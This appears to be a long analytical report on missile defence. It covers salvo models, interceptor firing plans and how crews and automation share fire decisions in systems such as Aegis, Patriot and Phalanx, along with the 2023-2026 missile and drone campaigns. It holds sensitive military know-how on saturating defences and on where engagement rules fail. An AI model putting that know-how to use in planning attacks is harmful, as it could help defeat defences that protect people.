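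Suppose two ships can each stop six missiles, and two hits put a ship out of action. If twelve missiles come, six at each ship, the defenders stop them all. Hughes assumed that nothing gets past a defence until it is saturated and that every well-aimed missile hits after that, so the thirteenth missile and each one after it is a hit. An attack of sixteen missiles, one third larger, therefore scores four hits, enough to put both ships out of action.

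Hughes called this kind of situation unstable. It arises when each side's missiles are powerful compared with the number of hits the ships can take, and he thought modern warships were especially exposed because they can take so few. Brian Galvin, a US Navy lieutenant, explained the idea to other officers in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991). He quoted a "law" from Jeffrey Cares, one of Hughes's students, that damage is proportional to the part of the attack that survives the defence, divided by the ships' staying power.

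The result changes if all twelve missiles go to one ship and the other cannot help, perhaps because it is too far away or the missiles are still below its horizon. The targeted ship stops six and the other six hit it, three times as many as it takes to put it out of action. The second ship does not fire. The number of missiles and the strength of the defence are the same as before, and only the targets have changed.

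Hughes's basic equations assume an even spread of shots across targets, but he pointed out that this may be the worst choice for the attacker. He added that the point had limited practical value at the time. The best distribution is easy to calculate with complete knowledge and perfect control of every shot, but commanders had never had enough of either, even when they could see their targets. Cooperative missiles that exchange target information would remove part of this difficulty, so the model gives a reason to take them seriously beyond their arriving together. It also gives defending ships a strong reason to be able to protect one another.

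Hughes accounted for the crew in a fuller version of the model. He multiplied the number of missiles a ship can stop by two fractions between 0 and 1, one for how ready the defenders are and one for how well trained they are. If the two ships in the example are at 75% of their potential, each stops 4.5 missiles on average. An evenly spread attack of twelve then produces three hits, compared with none if the ships were at full potential. Hughes wrote that human operators "seldom achieve the full potential of their machines" in combat.

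In this version of the model, automation could at best raise both fractions to 1. Even a perfect automatic defence would stop only six missiles per ship, so the seventh would hit. That supports the view that equipment limits a defence more than its crew does, but the model partly assumes this result because Hughes took the number six as given. The radar-horizon example shows that the number of shots depends on how quickly someone decides. A slow crew therefore reduces the maximum number of missiles a ship can stop, as well as falling short of that maximum.

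In a 1990 thesis, US Navy lieutenant Thomas Beall tested this simple model and its gunnery counterpart against fourteen battles of the two world wars. They represented each battle fairly well, but he had to enter what had really happened, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. According to Hughes, nobody can know these inputs in advance, so the model has practically no power to predict a battle, and he believed that more detailed models do no better. Cares compared the equations with 275 simulated missile battles and found differences, partly because ships fired at targets that other ships were already attacking. The model is therefore good for showing how strength, numbers and concentration affect one another, but not for predicting how many missiles a particular ship will stop.

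### What later models add

Hughes's sharp threshold comes from treating every quantity as a fixed number. Armstrong's *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (2005) instead treats each missile's hit and each interception as random. In such a model, some missiles get through before the defence reaches capacity, as in the 70% example, and the defence may by luck survive an attack that should have overwhelmed it.

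Armstrong later compared his equations with detailed simulations of 486 battles. They agreed well, even in small battles, but less well when the missiles' results depended on one another. This matters because the calculation for firing two interceptors at once assumes that their results are independent, and two interceptors that follow the same faulty track may both miss. If they always succeeded or failed together, the ship would use 24 interceptors and still expect 3.6 leakers, the same as if it had fired one at each missile. Checking the result of the first shot before firing the second helps if the radar has corrected the track in the meantime, but not if the ship's interceptors cannot hit that type of missile.

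In *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, Michael Atkinson and Moshe Kress of the Naval Postgraduate School weighed the number of threats that got through against the number of interceptors spent. They considered 10 to 20 incoming threats, a stock of 100 interceptors, and kill probabilities of 70% and 90%. Being able to look once between shots, to see whether the target had been destroyed, made a large difference. A second look added much less, especially at 90%, because most targets were already destroyed by then. They suggested that defenders should invest in sensors and command systems that provide one look, and that paying for more might not be worthwhile.

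The table of firing plans shows the same pattern. To keep expected leakers to 0.32, the ship needs 36 interceptors without a look, 19.2 with one and 16.7 with two. For the debate about autonomy, this means that the seconds that allow a first look are much more valuable than any after that.

Atkinson and Kress also proved that a defender who can fire several times should use small salvos first and larger ones later. In the 70% example, firing one interceptor at each missile and then two at any that survive uses 19.2 interceptors on average. Reversing the order gives the same protection but uses about 25, because the defender fires twelve extra interceptors before knowing which targets need them.

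They then included "soft" defences such as jamming and decoys, which do not run out the way interceptors do. Soft defences can make assessment harder, because a missile whose guidance has failed from jamming may keep flying and appear to work for some time, so a defender may waste an interceptor on it. A crew or machine that recognises such a missile early saves interceptors without having to fire faster.

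In their model, threats come one at a time and the defender deals with each in turn, so targets never queue for a decision. The model also assumes that the defender always knows whether an interceptor has hit. The results are therefore more useful for studying how to save interceptors than how crews cope with simultaneous arrivals.

*Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022), by Ma, Wu and Liu of China's National University of Defense Technology, treats missiles like customers at a counter. Each ship has a certain number of fire units, and each unit can deal with one missile at a time. The other missiles wait in the queue while they continue to fly toward the target, and a missile gets through if it arrives before a unit is free to deal with it.

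In the main example, each of four ships has seven fire units, and each unit needs an average of one minute per missile, so a ship can handle one missile about every 8.6 seconds. If each ship guards one direction and missiles arrive from there every nine seconds, its units are busy 95% of the time. If they arrive every eight seconds, the queue grows for as long as the attack lasts. Faster decisions would save at most the part of each minute that the crew spends deciding.

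Ma and colleagues found that ships that share targets let fewer missiles through than ships that each guard one direction. The advantage is plausible, particularly in a lopsided attack like the one in Hughes's model, but their calculation probably exaggerates it. They work out the wait for each direction as if a ship's fire units had no other missiles to deal with, then add up the results. But when missiles come from all sides, the same units have to serve every direction.

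### What faster decisions cannot change

Taking the crew out of the decision can reduce delay, but it cannot increase the number of interceptors, the number of engagements a ship can run at once, or the distance at which its radar detects a missile.

If an attack includes more missiles than the ship has interceptors, the speed of the decision hardly matters. Atkinson and Kress showed that the defender should then never fire more than one interceptor at the same target at once. The expected number of kills is the number of interceptors multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. With 20 interceptors, a 70% chance and 30 incoming missiles, the ship can expect to stop 14, and 16 get through. Checking the result of each shot before firing the next does not improve this, provided the ship has time to fire its 20 interceptors at 20 different targets. Atkinson and Kress thought this case less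 realistic than one in which the ship has enough interceptors, since attackers have often sent fewer than ten threats at a time. The wars of 2023 to 2026 are a better test of how often stocks run short.

Interceptors are also expensive to replace, at $2 million to $10 million each according to Atkinson and Kress. At those prices, the eight or so interceptors that a quicker decision saved in the earlier example would be worth roughly $17 million to $84 million. Automation can therefore make a stock of interceptors last longer, which is a real argument for it, but the benefit ends when the stock runs out.

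A ship's guidance channels also limit how many missiles it can engage at once, because many interceptors need help from its radar during some or all of their flight. Suppose the ship facing twelve fast missiles has six channels, and each stays busy until its interceptor reaches the target. With one 6-second approval for each round of firing, the ship has time for two rounds. It needs both to fire once at every missile, so expected leakers rise from 1.08 to 3.6. A machine that needed 3 seconds would do no better, since it would also get two rounds. Only a delay of less than two seconds would allow a third round and reduce leakers. Interceptors with their own radar seekers need the ship's help for less of their flight, which eases this limit without changing who decides to fire.

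The total time available for defence depends on detection range. Raising a ship's radar from 20 metres to 30 would be a major change to the ship, but by the formula above it would add only about 4 kilometres of range. That gives 14 more seconds against the slower missile and less than 5 against the faster one. An aircraft carrying a radar can detect low-flying missiles from much farther away, which is one of several ways to gain time without automating the decision.

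These limits do not always apply. The ship that approved targets one by one against fast missiles was limited by how fast its crew could approve them, and it still had plenty of interceptors when eight missiles hit it or flew past its defences untouched. Once the crew approves the targets as a group, the guidance channels become the limit, and in a long war the stock of interceptors may matter more than either. Whether autonomy would help a particular defence depends on which of these limits it reaches first. A navy that automated its decisions without buying interceptors or guidance channels could find that one of those had become the limit instead.

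### Why ballistic missiles are different

Most of the pressure in these examples comes from missiles that stay low. A ballistic missile climbs to the edge of the atmosphere or far above it, where radars can detect it from a long way off, and it follows a fairly predictable path once its engine stops. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the flight time on an efficient trajectory is √(2 × distance / gravity), which is about 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes, for 1,000 kilometres. An operator who needed 72 seconds to approve twelve targets separately could do so several times in that period.

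The crew may still get only one round of firing. A missile on that trajectory comes down at about 3.1 kilometres per second, so if the defence can reach only 60 kilometres out, the missile is within its reach for about 19 seconds. The crew has minutes to decide on the first shot but almost no time to check the result before a second, so it may have to fire two interceptors at each missile. Software that judged the first result within a few seconds might make a second round possible. This is a reason to automate assessing the result and firing again, but it gives little reason to automate the original decision to shoot. Interceptors that reach much farther out ease the problem, and Atkinson and Kress include ballistic missiles among the threats that a defender may be able to engage several times.

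A defender has much less time to act if it tries to destroy the missile soon after launch, while its engine is burning or before it releases its warheads. According to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026), which examines interceptors in orbit, the time limits remain severe even in the slightly longer period before the missile releases its warheads and decoys. An attacker who launches many missiles together can overwhelm the few interceptors that are overhead. Some of the rockets could be cheap decoys, and the defence would have to commit its interceptors before it could tell which rockets were real.

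## How do operators and machines share the work in today's missile defences?

In nearly all missile defences, software finds the target, follows it and aims the weapon. The systems differ in who gives the order to fire and in how easily an operator can stop a shot. Many can fire by themselves, but their crews often use that ability only against attacks that would leave a person no time to decide.

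### How common automatic firing is

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had counted 30 countries with supervised weapons. Such weapons probably did not spread that fast. The SIPRI survey also includes "semi-automatic" systems, in which a person gives the order to fire, while Scharre and Horowitz counted only weapons that can fire on their own under human supervision. Neither count shows how often crews use automatic firing.

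Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the technology to the Mark 56, an American system from the Second World War, and judge that the operating principle has not changed since. A radar detects an object, and a computer uses the object's speed and path to assess whether it is a threat.

Public descriptions of individual systems are often vague or contradictory. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, compiled open sources on 28 systems and warned that nobody outside the armed forces can be sure exactly what the systems can do or what rules their crews follow. One source describes Russia's AK-630M naval gun as "completely automatic" and needing no supervision, while another describes an operator supervising it from a command centre. For the French Crotale missile system, their sources describe an operator who has only a short time to object.

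In Britain's Rapier missile system, the radar sorted friends from enemies and a soldier then engaged the target by hand, according to a member of the Royal Artillery. Boulanin and Verbruggen give Rapier six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. Watts and Bode list response times of six seconds for Crotale and five to six for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun, whose maker says it performs the whole process automatically. On these figures, Rapier was about as fast with a soldier at the controls as the automatic systems were. The comparison is rough because the sources do not explain exactly when each measurement starts and stops, but it is a reason to doubt that a person always makes a defence slow.

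### Phalanx

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is the last defence of American warships against missiles. In automatic mode, according to Watts and Bode, its search radar picks up a missile about 10 miles (16 kilometres) away, a second radar locks on at about 5 miles, and the gun opens fire at about 2 miles. It keeps firing until the missile is no longer a threat, then turns to the next one or stops.

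A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes about 16 seconds to cover the distance between lock-on and the first shot, and one flying at 900 metres per second takes about 5. An operator has that long to notice a mistake and override the gun before the first burst.

Before it fires, the software checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that guns of this kind rarely carry friend-or-foe equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. A friendly aircraft heading for the ship at a speed within the limits could therefore pass all three checks and be fired on. The crew has to prevent this beforehand by keeping aircraft out of the way or leaving the gun in manual mode.

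Newer versions of the gun have control stations that let operators look at helicopters and fast boats before firing, because these targets leave enough time to do so. In the land-based C-RAM version, the operator approves every target. Operators and the gun therefore share the work in three different ways, depending on how fast the target is and how many friendly aircraft are likely to be nearby.

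### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers, and several allied navies use it too. It connects a radar to the ship's missiles and other weapons. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, describes a system that first classifies a track as, say, a friendly aircraft or an incoming missile. If the track looks hostile, the system calculates how to hit it and chooses a weapon, and can then launch without any human action. Operators watch the whole sequence on their consoles.

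The Navy normally puts a break in Aegis's firing sequence just before launch, so that a person has to approve it. The break is partly in the software and partly a physical switch with a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which disables the missile launchers regardless of the computer's output. Aegis is semi-autonomous with the break in place and human-supervised without it. Because the crew programs the software rule by rule, they could in principle let one kind of track proceed straight to launch and hold all others for approval.

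Operators interviewed by Montgomery gave two reasons for keeping the break. Officers regard a decision to use lethal force as the captain's, and operators do not fully trust the system. They find it hard to predict how its rules will interact, and they know that coastlines and turbulent air can make a radar show objects that do not exist or miss real ones.

Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea on an American destroyer whose Aegis system is set to wait for permission. When the crew sounds the alarm, the supersonic missiles are less than five seconds from hitting the ship, and they do hit it. The story illustrates her argument but doesn't prove it. In the previous section's example, a missile flying at three times the speed of sound, 5 metres above the water, would take about 27 seconds to reach a ship from the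 radar horizon. The fictional crew loses most of that time before the alarm, and a faster alarm might have helped as much as automatic firing.

### A rule that decides before the attack

When Aegis fires without approval, it follows pre-set engagement rules that the US Navy calls doctrine statements. Operators type these into the system as "if-then" instructions. Montgomery lists the conditions the rules can use: a track's distance, bearing, height, course and speed, how close it will pass, its identity, its friend-or-foe reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Before a deployment, the crew learns which threats to expect in the region and writes rules to match, and it should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

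Suppose a crew enters a rule that permits fire only at tracks flying faster than 270 metres per second, below 500 metres, and on course to come within 1 kilometre of the ship. The numbers are invented, and a real rule would have more conditions.

| Track | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | Heading for the ship? | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile | 300 | 5 | Yes | Fires |
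| Fighter on patrol | 250 | 8,000 | Yes | Holds fire |
| Fighter flying low and fast | 290 | 100 | Yes | Fires |
| Airliner cruising with a strong tailwind | 300 | 10,500 | Yes | Holds fire |
| Airliner coming in to land | 75 | 400 | Yes | Holds fire |
| Slow attack drone | 50 | 100 | Yes | Holds fire |
| Missile diving from a great height | 900 | 15,000 | Yes | Holds fire until the missile is below 500 metres |

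The missile meets all three conditions, so the system fires at it without human approval. The airliner coming in to land is safe because it is too slow to meet the speed condition. The cruising airliner has an ordinary airspeed of 250 metres per second, but the radar measures its speed over the ground, which the wind has raised to that of the missile. Only the height condition protects this airliner, so the crew needs to be sure that the radar measures height correctly.

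Under the rule, the system would fire at the low-flying fighter whether it was an enemy or a friendly aircraft returning in a hurry. Raising the speed limit to 310 metres per second would spare the fighter but also let the missile through. The crew could add a condition that blocks fire at any aircraft giving a friendly reply, which would protect friendly pilots whose equipment works. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, such equipment can only confirm friends, so an aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken radio.

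The last two rows show threats that the rule would miss. For the diving missile, the crew might write a second rule that permits fire at anything heading for the ship faster than 500 metres per second, at any height. That rule would cover the missile, but also a friendly fighter approaching at high supersonic speed. Each rule seems sensible, but the danger comes from having both in force, and Montgomery's operators found this kind of interaction hard to follow. The slow drone is a smaller problem because it needs more than three minutes to cover 10 kilometres at 50 metres per second, which gives an operator time to decide.

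Crews can also mark areas where the system may not fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that air defences generally receive updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft during operations, and use them to work out where it is safe to engage. Someone has to keep that information current, because an airliner that has left its usual route to avoid a storm may be outside the protected corridor.

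When the crew wrote this rule, before any missile appeared, they decided that a low, fast, approaching object was dangerous enough to destroy without a further look. They accepted some risk to a fighter to stop the missile. During the attack, the operator's remaining task is to notice a track that fits the rule but should not be a target.

### Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. The Army designed it to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it for ballistic missiles. CSIS's *Patriot* lists 18 countries that operate the system and describes a typical battery as a radar, a control station, several launchers and support vehicles.

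The crew sets the modes for identifying and engaging targets separately. A U.S. Army field manual (2016) describes an automatic or manual mode for identification and an automatic or semi-automatic mode for engagement. A crew can therefore let the computer identify tracks but keep the order to fire. If it sets both to automatic, the computer identifies and engages targets, and the operators can only intervene to stop it.

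In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system launches nothing until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the system for more than 35 years. His diagram of the process shows that operators can also abort an interceptor in flight.

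Hawley's main objection to automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing. Once it is on, the crew has few chances to influence the computer's choices, for example by telling it to treat one group of tracks more cautiously than another. He traces this to the software, which the contractor had adapted from Safeguard, an American defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, where nearly any fast object would be a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and confusing radar returns, where the software is more likely to misjudge a track.

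Operators can also prevent a launch by putting the launchers on standby. Commanders in Iraq ordered units to do this in 2003, after a Patriot battery had destroyed a British jet. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire, so commanders got a second look at each target. However, while the computer is in automatic mode, an order to return the launchers to ready also permits it to fire at any track it has already judged to be a missile.

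### Iron Dome and Trophy

Israel's Iron Dome defends towns and other areas against rockets. It sorts them mainly by predicting where each will land. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, who cite the arms maker Raytheon, it uses this prediction to assess whether a rocket is worth an interceptor. If 70 of 100 incoming rockets will land in open fields, firing two interceptors at each of the other 30 takes 60, compared with 200 for the whole group. Software can calculate 100 landing points much faster than a crew could.

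Someone still has to decide in advance which places are worth defending. Iron Dome, like Patriot, can wait for an operator's approval or fire under supervision, and Boulanin and Verbruggen write that the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. They found too little public information on the rules for using such systems to make a detailed comparison.

Trophy, another Israeli system, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles by destroying rockets and anti-tank missiles just before they hit. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second. Boulanin and Verbruggen quote an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 vehicle-protection systems they examined detect, select and engage targets on their own, because a person would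 not have time to approve or even supervise the shot.

The vehicle's crew can switch the system off but cannot veto its first shot, so it must decide whether to have the system on before anyone has fired. The risk falls mainly on people close to the vehicle, including soldiers walking beside it, because many such systems use explosive charges to destroy the incoming round. The US military pioneered these defences but in 2017 had still not formally fielded one, partly because of this danger. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war, but add that armed forces have used such systems in combat too little for outsiders to know much about their effects.

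When Trophy is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its remote operator. This prevents it from accidentally becoming a fully autonomous weapon, but it also leaves the vehicle unprotected whenever an enemy jams the link.

### When crews switch to automatic, and who decides

Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that last-ditch guns such as Phalanx normally run in supervised mode, although they found no direct evidence of this for each system. They report that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles.

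Montgomery writes that captains of American warships may delegate some responsibilities to the tactical action officers who run the fight from the ship's combat centre, but that naval culture expects the captain to make any decision to use lethal force. In her judgment, US Navy captains almost never choose supervised mode. One reason is that a missile fired by mistake near China could start a political crisis.

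The Army's rules for using Patriot's automatic mode have changed several times. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Patriot later gained the ability to engage ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley explains that the technical steps of such an engagement are too complex and too quick for people to carry out directly. He considers automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, but after 1991 the Army relied on it more widely. The Army tightened control after Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

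Authority also moved away from the crews. After the second of those accidents, the Air Force, which has operational control of American Patriot units, withdrew their permission to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot. This rule works for aircraft because crews usually have time to call headquarters. They often don't have time when the target is a short-range ballistic missile, so for ballistic missiles someone has to give permission in advance or accept that the battery may not fire. Other countries that operate Patriot make their own arrangements.

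Hawley thinks a large ballistic missile attack clearly requires automatic firing, because operators who approved each shot, or interfered too often, could be overwhelmed. He wants armies to choose the firing mode according to the situation, and to train crews well enough to know when to distrust the computer.

That choice depends on warning. A captain who expects an attack can remove the break before launch, and a battery commander can change modes when headquarters reports that missiles are on their way. In a surprise attack, the crew starts in the mode it was already using, which in peacetime usually means waiting for approval. Switching to automatic firing then takes up some of the seconds it should save. Montgomery's fictional destroyer has this problem, and so would any real ship patrolling near a potential enemy at a time of neither peace nor war.

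### Networks that connect any radar to any launcher

Most of these systems were developed as closed units, in which a battery or ship fires at targets its own radar detects. Armed forces are now trying to connect them so that any suitable radar can supply the data for any suitable launcher. The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which Poland has also bought, is designed to do this.

A short CNAS history of automation describes SAGE, a network that directed US air defence from the late 1950s. It turned reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range of each target. The operators then ordered an engagement. In newer systems, a launcher can fire using another system's radar data without first finding the target with its own radar.

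In October 2019 the US Army and the Missile Defense Agency tested whether Patriot could launch on data from THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, reports that the target was a short-range ballistic missile and that the engagement was simulated. The test therefore examined only the connection between the two systems. Lockheed Martin's *Integrated Combat System* advertises a move toward "one common architecture" across the US surface fleet. This describes the company's goal and does not show how many ships have reached it.

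A network could reduce the need for automatic firing by giving crews more time. In the previous section's example, an operator approving the faster missiles one by one could approve only four of the twelve in time. If another radar, perhaps on an aircraft, reports the same missiles at 60 kilometres, the operator can approve ten. A crew that approves the whole group at once could study it for 20 seconds instead of 6 and still have time for two rounds of firing. This assumes that the network can guide interceptors to targets the ship cannot see, which is the difficult part.

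Networks also create problems for the operator. The person approving a shot may be looking at a track from a distant radar and have no independent way to check it. If that radar misidentifies an airliner, every connected launcher receives the same error, whereas separate batteries might have identified it differently. It is also less clear who should approve a shot when one unit owns the radar, another owns the launcher and a headquarters elsewhere holds the authority to fire.

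### What AI has changed so far

Warships have for years had software that ranks threats and proposes a weapon, although this is sometimes presented as a new use of AI. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, an undated text that appears to be US Navy training material, describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which combines data from several sensors into one track for each target, ranks the targets and recommends engagements to the operators. In automatic mode, the system fires, jams the missile, launches decoys or combines these responses.

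These functions generally follow rules that programmers and crews wrote. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts the fixed "if-then" code in Aegis and Patriot with machine learning. With fixed code, the same input should give the same result, and engineers can trace a mistake afterwards. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples and can fail without warning when it encounters something unlike them. For example, a model trained on the missiles of one war might misjudge a new type in the next.

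The most specific claims of newer AI in air defence come from Russia. Watts and Bode cite reports that in 2018 the Russian Aerospace Forces tested a control system "with elements of Artificial Intelligence" for the Pantsir and S-400 air defences. According to the reports, the system would share targets among batteries and skip analysis at command posts. In 2020, unnamed military sources told Russian media that front-line Pantsir units had received it and that it selected the best tactic against an attack. Watts and Bode could not find a full technical description. "Elements of Artificial Intelligence" might mean machine learning or a better set of fixed rules, and the reports come from people with an interest in making the system sound advanced.

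An upgrade to the Goalkeeper gun is equally hard to classify. The modernised gun finished its sea trials in 2018. According to Dutch reports, its new algorithms detect targets faster and switch between them sooner. These algorithms may not use machine learning, and outsiders cannot tell whether the operator's role has changed.

The clearest public reports of commercial AI models in combat concern attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, inside a targeting system called Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran. The software helped propose targets for people to consider, and these targets did not have to be hit within seconds. A recommendation that nobody can explain is riskier in missile defence. Crew members can test a fixed rule beforehand against a fighter and an airliner, as in the table above, and find where it fails. They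 can also test a trained model on many examples, but they cannot read its rule to find the cases they forgot to test.

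## Did the mass attacks of 2023 to 2026 outrun the crews?

Between late 2023 and the end of 2026, crews in the Red Sea, Israel, the Gulf states and Ukraine faced missiles and drones in numbers that few defenders had met before. Officials and analysts have blamed radars that missed incoming weapons and shortages of interceptors, among many other causes, for the weapons that got through, but seldom a crew that took too long to approve a shot. However, there is no good public evidence that fast missiles cooperated in flight in any of these attacks, and armed forces rarely reveal whether a person or a computer gave the order to fire. The record is therefore only an indirect test of the claim that crews are too slow.

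### Single missiles and crowded screens in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden in late 2023. The U.S. Navy says the destroyer USS Carney had 51 combat engagements during its time in the Red Sea. There is no reliable interception rate for the whole campaign. USNI News' *Timeline* (2024) lists American announcements beside Houthi claims, and the two sides sometimes describe different events.

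The Houthis could do damage without large salvos. In January 2024 a single ballistic missile hit the tanker Marlin Luanda, according to Fortune's *Houthis attack American warship, escalating Middle East crisis* (2024). On 6 February 2024 they fired six anti-ship ballistic missiles between 1:45 a.m. and 4:30 p.m., according to US Central Command's *Iranian-Backed Houthi Terrorists conduct Multiple Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Attacks* (2024). That averages about one missile every three hours, far too spread out for them to cooperate or to saturate a ship's defences.

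Even so, the crews had little time for each missile. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reports that Carney's crew had "mere seconds" to respond to ballistic missiles. By the formula used earlier, a missile fired from 200 kilometres away flies for a little over three minutes, so "mere seconds" presumably refers to the time left after the crew has detected it and worked out where it is going. Carney's commander, Jeremy Robertson, said this required complete confidence in his tactical action officers, watch teams and systems. He seems to have relied on other officers to act without waiting for him, although Montgomery had found that naval culture expected the captain to make such decisions. Robertson's remark does not show whether the crew also let the computer fire.

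One of the closest calls involved a lone cruise missile. USS Gravely shot it down on 30 January 2024 and was not damaged, according to Central Command. The partisan American news site RedState reported in *US Navy Ship Has Close Call With Houthi Missile* (2024) that the missile came within a mile of the ship before the Phalanx gun engaged it. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds. It is unclear why the missile got so close or whether the gun was in automatic mode, but a single missile could not have saturated the destroyer's defences.

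*Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) gives the fullest account of the workload, drawing on interviews with naval officers. Between 10 and 20 sailors keep watch in a ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights. One serving officer found missiles easy to identify: "When a missile gets fired, I know what that is." Drones were harder because they behave like aircraft, which may be friendly.

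A former destroyer captain said that crews identify an unknown track and then check it again, because people or radars can confuse a drone's track with a nearby jet's. He called this hard with two aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. These crews struggled most with identification, well before anyone had to approve a shot, which partly supports Scharre. If an officer can immediately recognise a missile by its speed and origin, a pre-set rule probably can too, and asking for approval adds little. The same rule would be dangerous for drones, which are slower and easier to mistake for friendly aircraft.

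Sand and heat add false tracks to the radar picture. Some appear to approach the ship at 780 knots, about 400 metres per second, and then vanish. The former captain worried that sailors who delete such tracks all day might one day delete a real missile. Automatic firing would not necessarily help, because a system that fires based on speed and direction could shoot at a false track that the software had not filtered out.

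He also said that ships' systems regularly break down and that the Navy often moves sailors to new jobs before the team they trained with deploys. He thought it "lucky" that no weapon had hit a US Navy ship by January 2025. None of the officers in Ziezulewicz's article mentioned using Aegis's automatic mode.

### Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran's attack on Israel on 13 April 2024 was much larger than anything the Houthis launched at a single ship. *Coalition Air and Missile Defense* (McFeely, Giachinta and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, puts the total at almost 300 drones and missiles from Iran, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Israel shot down most of them. US forces destroyed more than 80 drones and at least six ballistic missiles, and British, French and Jordanian aircraft shot down several more drones.

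The defenders had plenty of warning. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shared intelligence about the attack before it began, and a drone flying at 185 kilometres per hour would need more than five hours to cover the roughly 1,000 kilometres from Iran to Israel. Iran could have timed its launches so that slow and fast weapons arrived close together, and McFeely and colleagues give no indication that the weapons communicated.

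Coordination between countries was the harder problem. A senior US defence official told Reuters that no country could have defeated the attack alone. McFeely and colleagues write that governments are often reluctant to share radar data, and that connections between their classified networks add delay. A defender with only seconds to act may receive a usable track too late, and removing the need for an operator's approval would not recover the time lost in sharing the data.

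Iran relied more heavily on ballistic missiles in October 2024 and June 2025, according to *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026). These reach Israel in 12 to 15 minutes, so Israel lost the hours of warning that drones give. After the June war, Israel's defence ministry reported that it had intercepted 86% of Iran's ballistic missiles, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank. The missiles that got through killed 28 civilians.

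Newser's *Iran Got Better at Outsmarting Israel's Missile Shield*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, gives the Israeli military's interception rate as 90% to 95% at first and about 86% over the whole war. More than about 14% of the missiles in later waves must therefore have got through, compared with 5% to 10% at the start.

Iran improved its results while firing fewer missiles at a time. It switched from large night attacks to smaller daytime waves from more locations, and varied its targets and the intervals between attacks. If the time needed to approve shots had been the defenders' main problem, the big early salvos should have succeeded most often. The comparison is imperfect, because other things may also have changed, such as the types of missile and Israel's willingness to use interceptors. But the Journal describes Iranian commanders adapting between waves, not missiles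 adapting in flight.

### The opening weeks of the 2026 war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Cicurel counted roughly 5,400 Iranian weapons fired at more than a dozen countries by late March, including about 1,560 ballistic missiles and 3,770 drones, and estimates that defenders stopped over 90% of them. Cicurel works for JINSA, a Washington group that promotes defence cooperation with Israel, and Cicurel's report calls for more air defences in the region.

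Less than a tenth of the weapons were fired at Israel, according to Armstrong (2026) in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*. He counted about 450 missile attacks on Israel in the first four weeks.

Most of the rest went to the Gulf states, where warning is much shorter. According to Cicurel, a ballistic missile reaches Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar or the UAE in three to ten minutes. Even a three-minute flight leaves more than the 72 seconds that the operator in the earlier example needed for twelve separate approvals, if a radar detects the missiles soon after launch.

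The Gulf states' own figures can show whether the heaviest attacks were the most successful. The table combines first-day counts from Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (Janes, 2026) with later totals from Al Arabiya English's *Iran’s drone and missile attacks on Gulf countries in numbers* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026).

| Official count, from 28 February 2026 | Detected | Intercepted | Share |
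|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, ballistic missiles, first day | 137 | 132 | 96% |
| UAE, ballistic missiles, to 4 March | 189 | 175 | 93% |
| UAE, drones, first day | 209 | 195 | 93% |
| UAE, drones, to 4 March | 941 | 876 | 93% |
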